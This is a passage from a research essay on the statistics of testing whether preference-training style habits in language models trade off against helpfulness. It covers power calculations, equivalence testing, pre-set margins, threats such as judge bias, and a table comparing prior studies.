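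The second round of training matters because a repair has many chances to pass by luck in this experiment. Two repaired arms, each tested at four values of $\beta$, make eight chances. If each had an independent 5% chance of passing wrongly, at least one would pass wrongly 34% of the time.

The more style features a model must keep within set margins, the more likely it is to fail by chance. Suppose there are 20 features with independent tests, and a feature that hasn't changed has an 80% chance of passing. A model with no side effects would pass all 20 tests only about 1% of the time. Researchers should therefore judge the trade-off by the few features that readers mind and report the rest separately.

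Fixing rules beforehand is practical. Zamaraeva and colleagues committed several of their predictions to a public code repository before running the tests.

If every experimental arm clearly failed, that would show only that matching and randomizing style don't remove the trade-off for these models and data. It would not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, though the evidence for that would grow as more methods failed.

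### How many comparisons it takes

Juzek and Ward's 52.4% preference for texts with suspect words is a useful test case. To distinguish it from 50%, researchers need roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{2\delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2.80}{2 \times 0.024}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}400$$

independent comparisons, where $\delta$ is the distance from 50%. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a preference of this size if it exists. For 90% power, the formula in Lee (2026), *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives about 4,600. Halving the preference quadruples either number.

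Juzek and Ward collected 4,039 ratings, but judging by the standard error of their regression, these carried only as much information as about 1,000 independent comparisons. An experiment of that size would detect a true preference of 52.4% only about a third of the time.

Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 30 pairs of texts. The reported variance between pairs is 0.006, which alone contributes a standard error of $\sqrt{0.006/30}$, or 1.4 points. More ratings of the same pairs would hardly reduce the uncertainty. About 410 pairs with ten ratings each would give 80% power, if differences between raters are small enough to ignore.

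Small samples are an old problem in this field. Card, Henderson and colleagues found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) that the most common design for human rating studies was too small to detect small differences between models. Lee adds that inconclusive comparisons often result from too few judgments rather than from models being equally good.

### Showing that a difference is negligible

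A repaired arm passes only if there is evidence that it lost almost none of the gain. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because a non-significant result may just mean that the data were too few or too variable, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim of no difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests:

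1. Choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as 2.4 points either way.
2. Test whether the data rule out a difference at or below −2.4.
3. Test whether they rule out a difference at or above +2.4.
4. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, treat the difference as negligible.

An equivalence test counts a preference as negligible if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within 2.4 percentage points of 50%. A preference can be statistically significant and still negligible, for example 50.8% with an interval from 50.3% to 51.3%. The 90% interval for Juzek and Ward's result runs from about 49.8% to 55.0%, so their data neither establish a preference nor rule out one large enough to matter.

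If raters are truly indifferent, showing that their preference lies within 2.4 percentage points of 50% takes about 3,700 comparisons at 80% power. This calculation uses the earlier formula but replaces 0.84 with 1.28, because the estimate could fall too far above or below 50%, and 1.96 with 1.645.

Even a margin of 2.4 points, though, may be too wide to rule out a slight preference. With $\beta = 0.02$, a 51% preference could raise a stock phrase from 1% of answers to 6.9%. Ruling out a preference that small would take about 21,400 comparisons. It is much easier to train the model and count how often the phrase appears. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2.6% of answers takes about 1,100 answers from each model and no raters.

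Measuring users' success takes the most data. Only a loss matters here, so a single one-sided test is enough. With success rates near 60%, ruling out a loss of 2 points takes about 7,400 independent attempts per arm. Ruling out a loss of 5 points takes only 1,200, but a repair could then lose nearly half of a 10-point gain and still pass.

Few researchers choose a margin before seeing their results, which leaves them free to pick a convenient one afterwards. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found none with a numerical margin declared in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from the data and acknowledges that they exclude only large effects. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets a better example by justifying its margin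 of 3 points on a 100-point scale as about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation.

Automated tests need fewer questions if every arm answers the same ones. Singh estimates that comparing a compressed model with its original on the knowledge test MMLU typically takes 2,164 questions for a 2-point margin, or 7,727 if researchers ignore the pairing. The lower figure suits testing only for a drop in score. Testing for equivalence in both directions would take about 3,000 questions.

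### Threats to the experiment

A model that rewrites answers into a common style may drop a caveat or correct a mistake, and the blind comparison would then measure the rewriter's changes. To check for this, people should answer the same factual questions using the original and rewritten versions of a sample of answers. Researchers should also report how often rewriting failed in each arm.

Model judges would make the experiment cheaper, but they have biases. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) offers a way to test whether they favor their own answers. Eight models each answered 620 medical questions, and all eight then ranked every set of answers, so the researchers could see whether a model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. Automatic scoring also needs checking. In one of Singh's tests, changing the rule for extracting the final answer raised a model's mathematics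 score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output.

If the SFT examples came from a preference-trained assistant, the starting checkpoint may already have the stylistic habit, so it would prove little if the model stayed close to that checkpoint after preference training. The researchers should also report how often the habit appears in the base model's output, and ideally repeat the experiment from an SFT model trained only on answers written by people.

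Outsiders can learn only so much from even a perfect experiment, because companies rarely publish their preference comparisons and the models that use "rather than" most are commercial. If ordinary public comparisons don't lead to frequent use of the phrase, as Tülu 3's apparently didn't, outsiders can't test whether that use is tied to a gain in helpfulness. A company could train the four arms itself and publish the success rates and word counts without releasing any comparisons.

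### Which requirements existing studies meet

Lamparth and colleagues' test of length penalties comes closest to this design. They tested three penalty strengths, with four seeds each, and looked for unintended changes. But they started from an assistant that had already gone through preference training, and their test involved no users or readers. The studies that changed style preferences in training did not measure what users accomplished, and the one study that measured users' success compared finished models.

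| Study | Copies or checkpoints of one model | Changed the style preference | Several strengths of training | Users' success or style-blind choice | Untargeted features in new answers | Readers judged whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Park and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| *ODIN* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: matched length | Partly | Yes: single answers |
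| Lamparth and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ettinger and colleagues | Yes | Length only | No | No | No | No |
| *Narrative Flattening* | Yes | No | No | No | Variety | No |
| Anand and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Partly: detectors | No |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Related phrases | No: short passages |
| Peng and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
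| Juzek and Ward | Base and finished only | No | No | No | Words only | Yes: short abstracts |
| Mozannar and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
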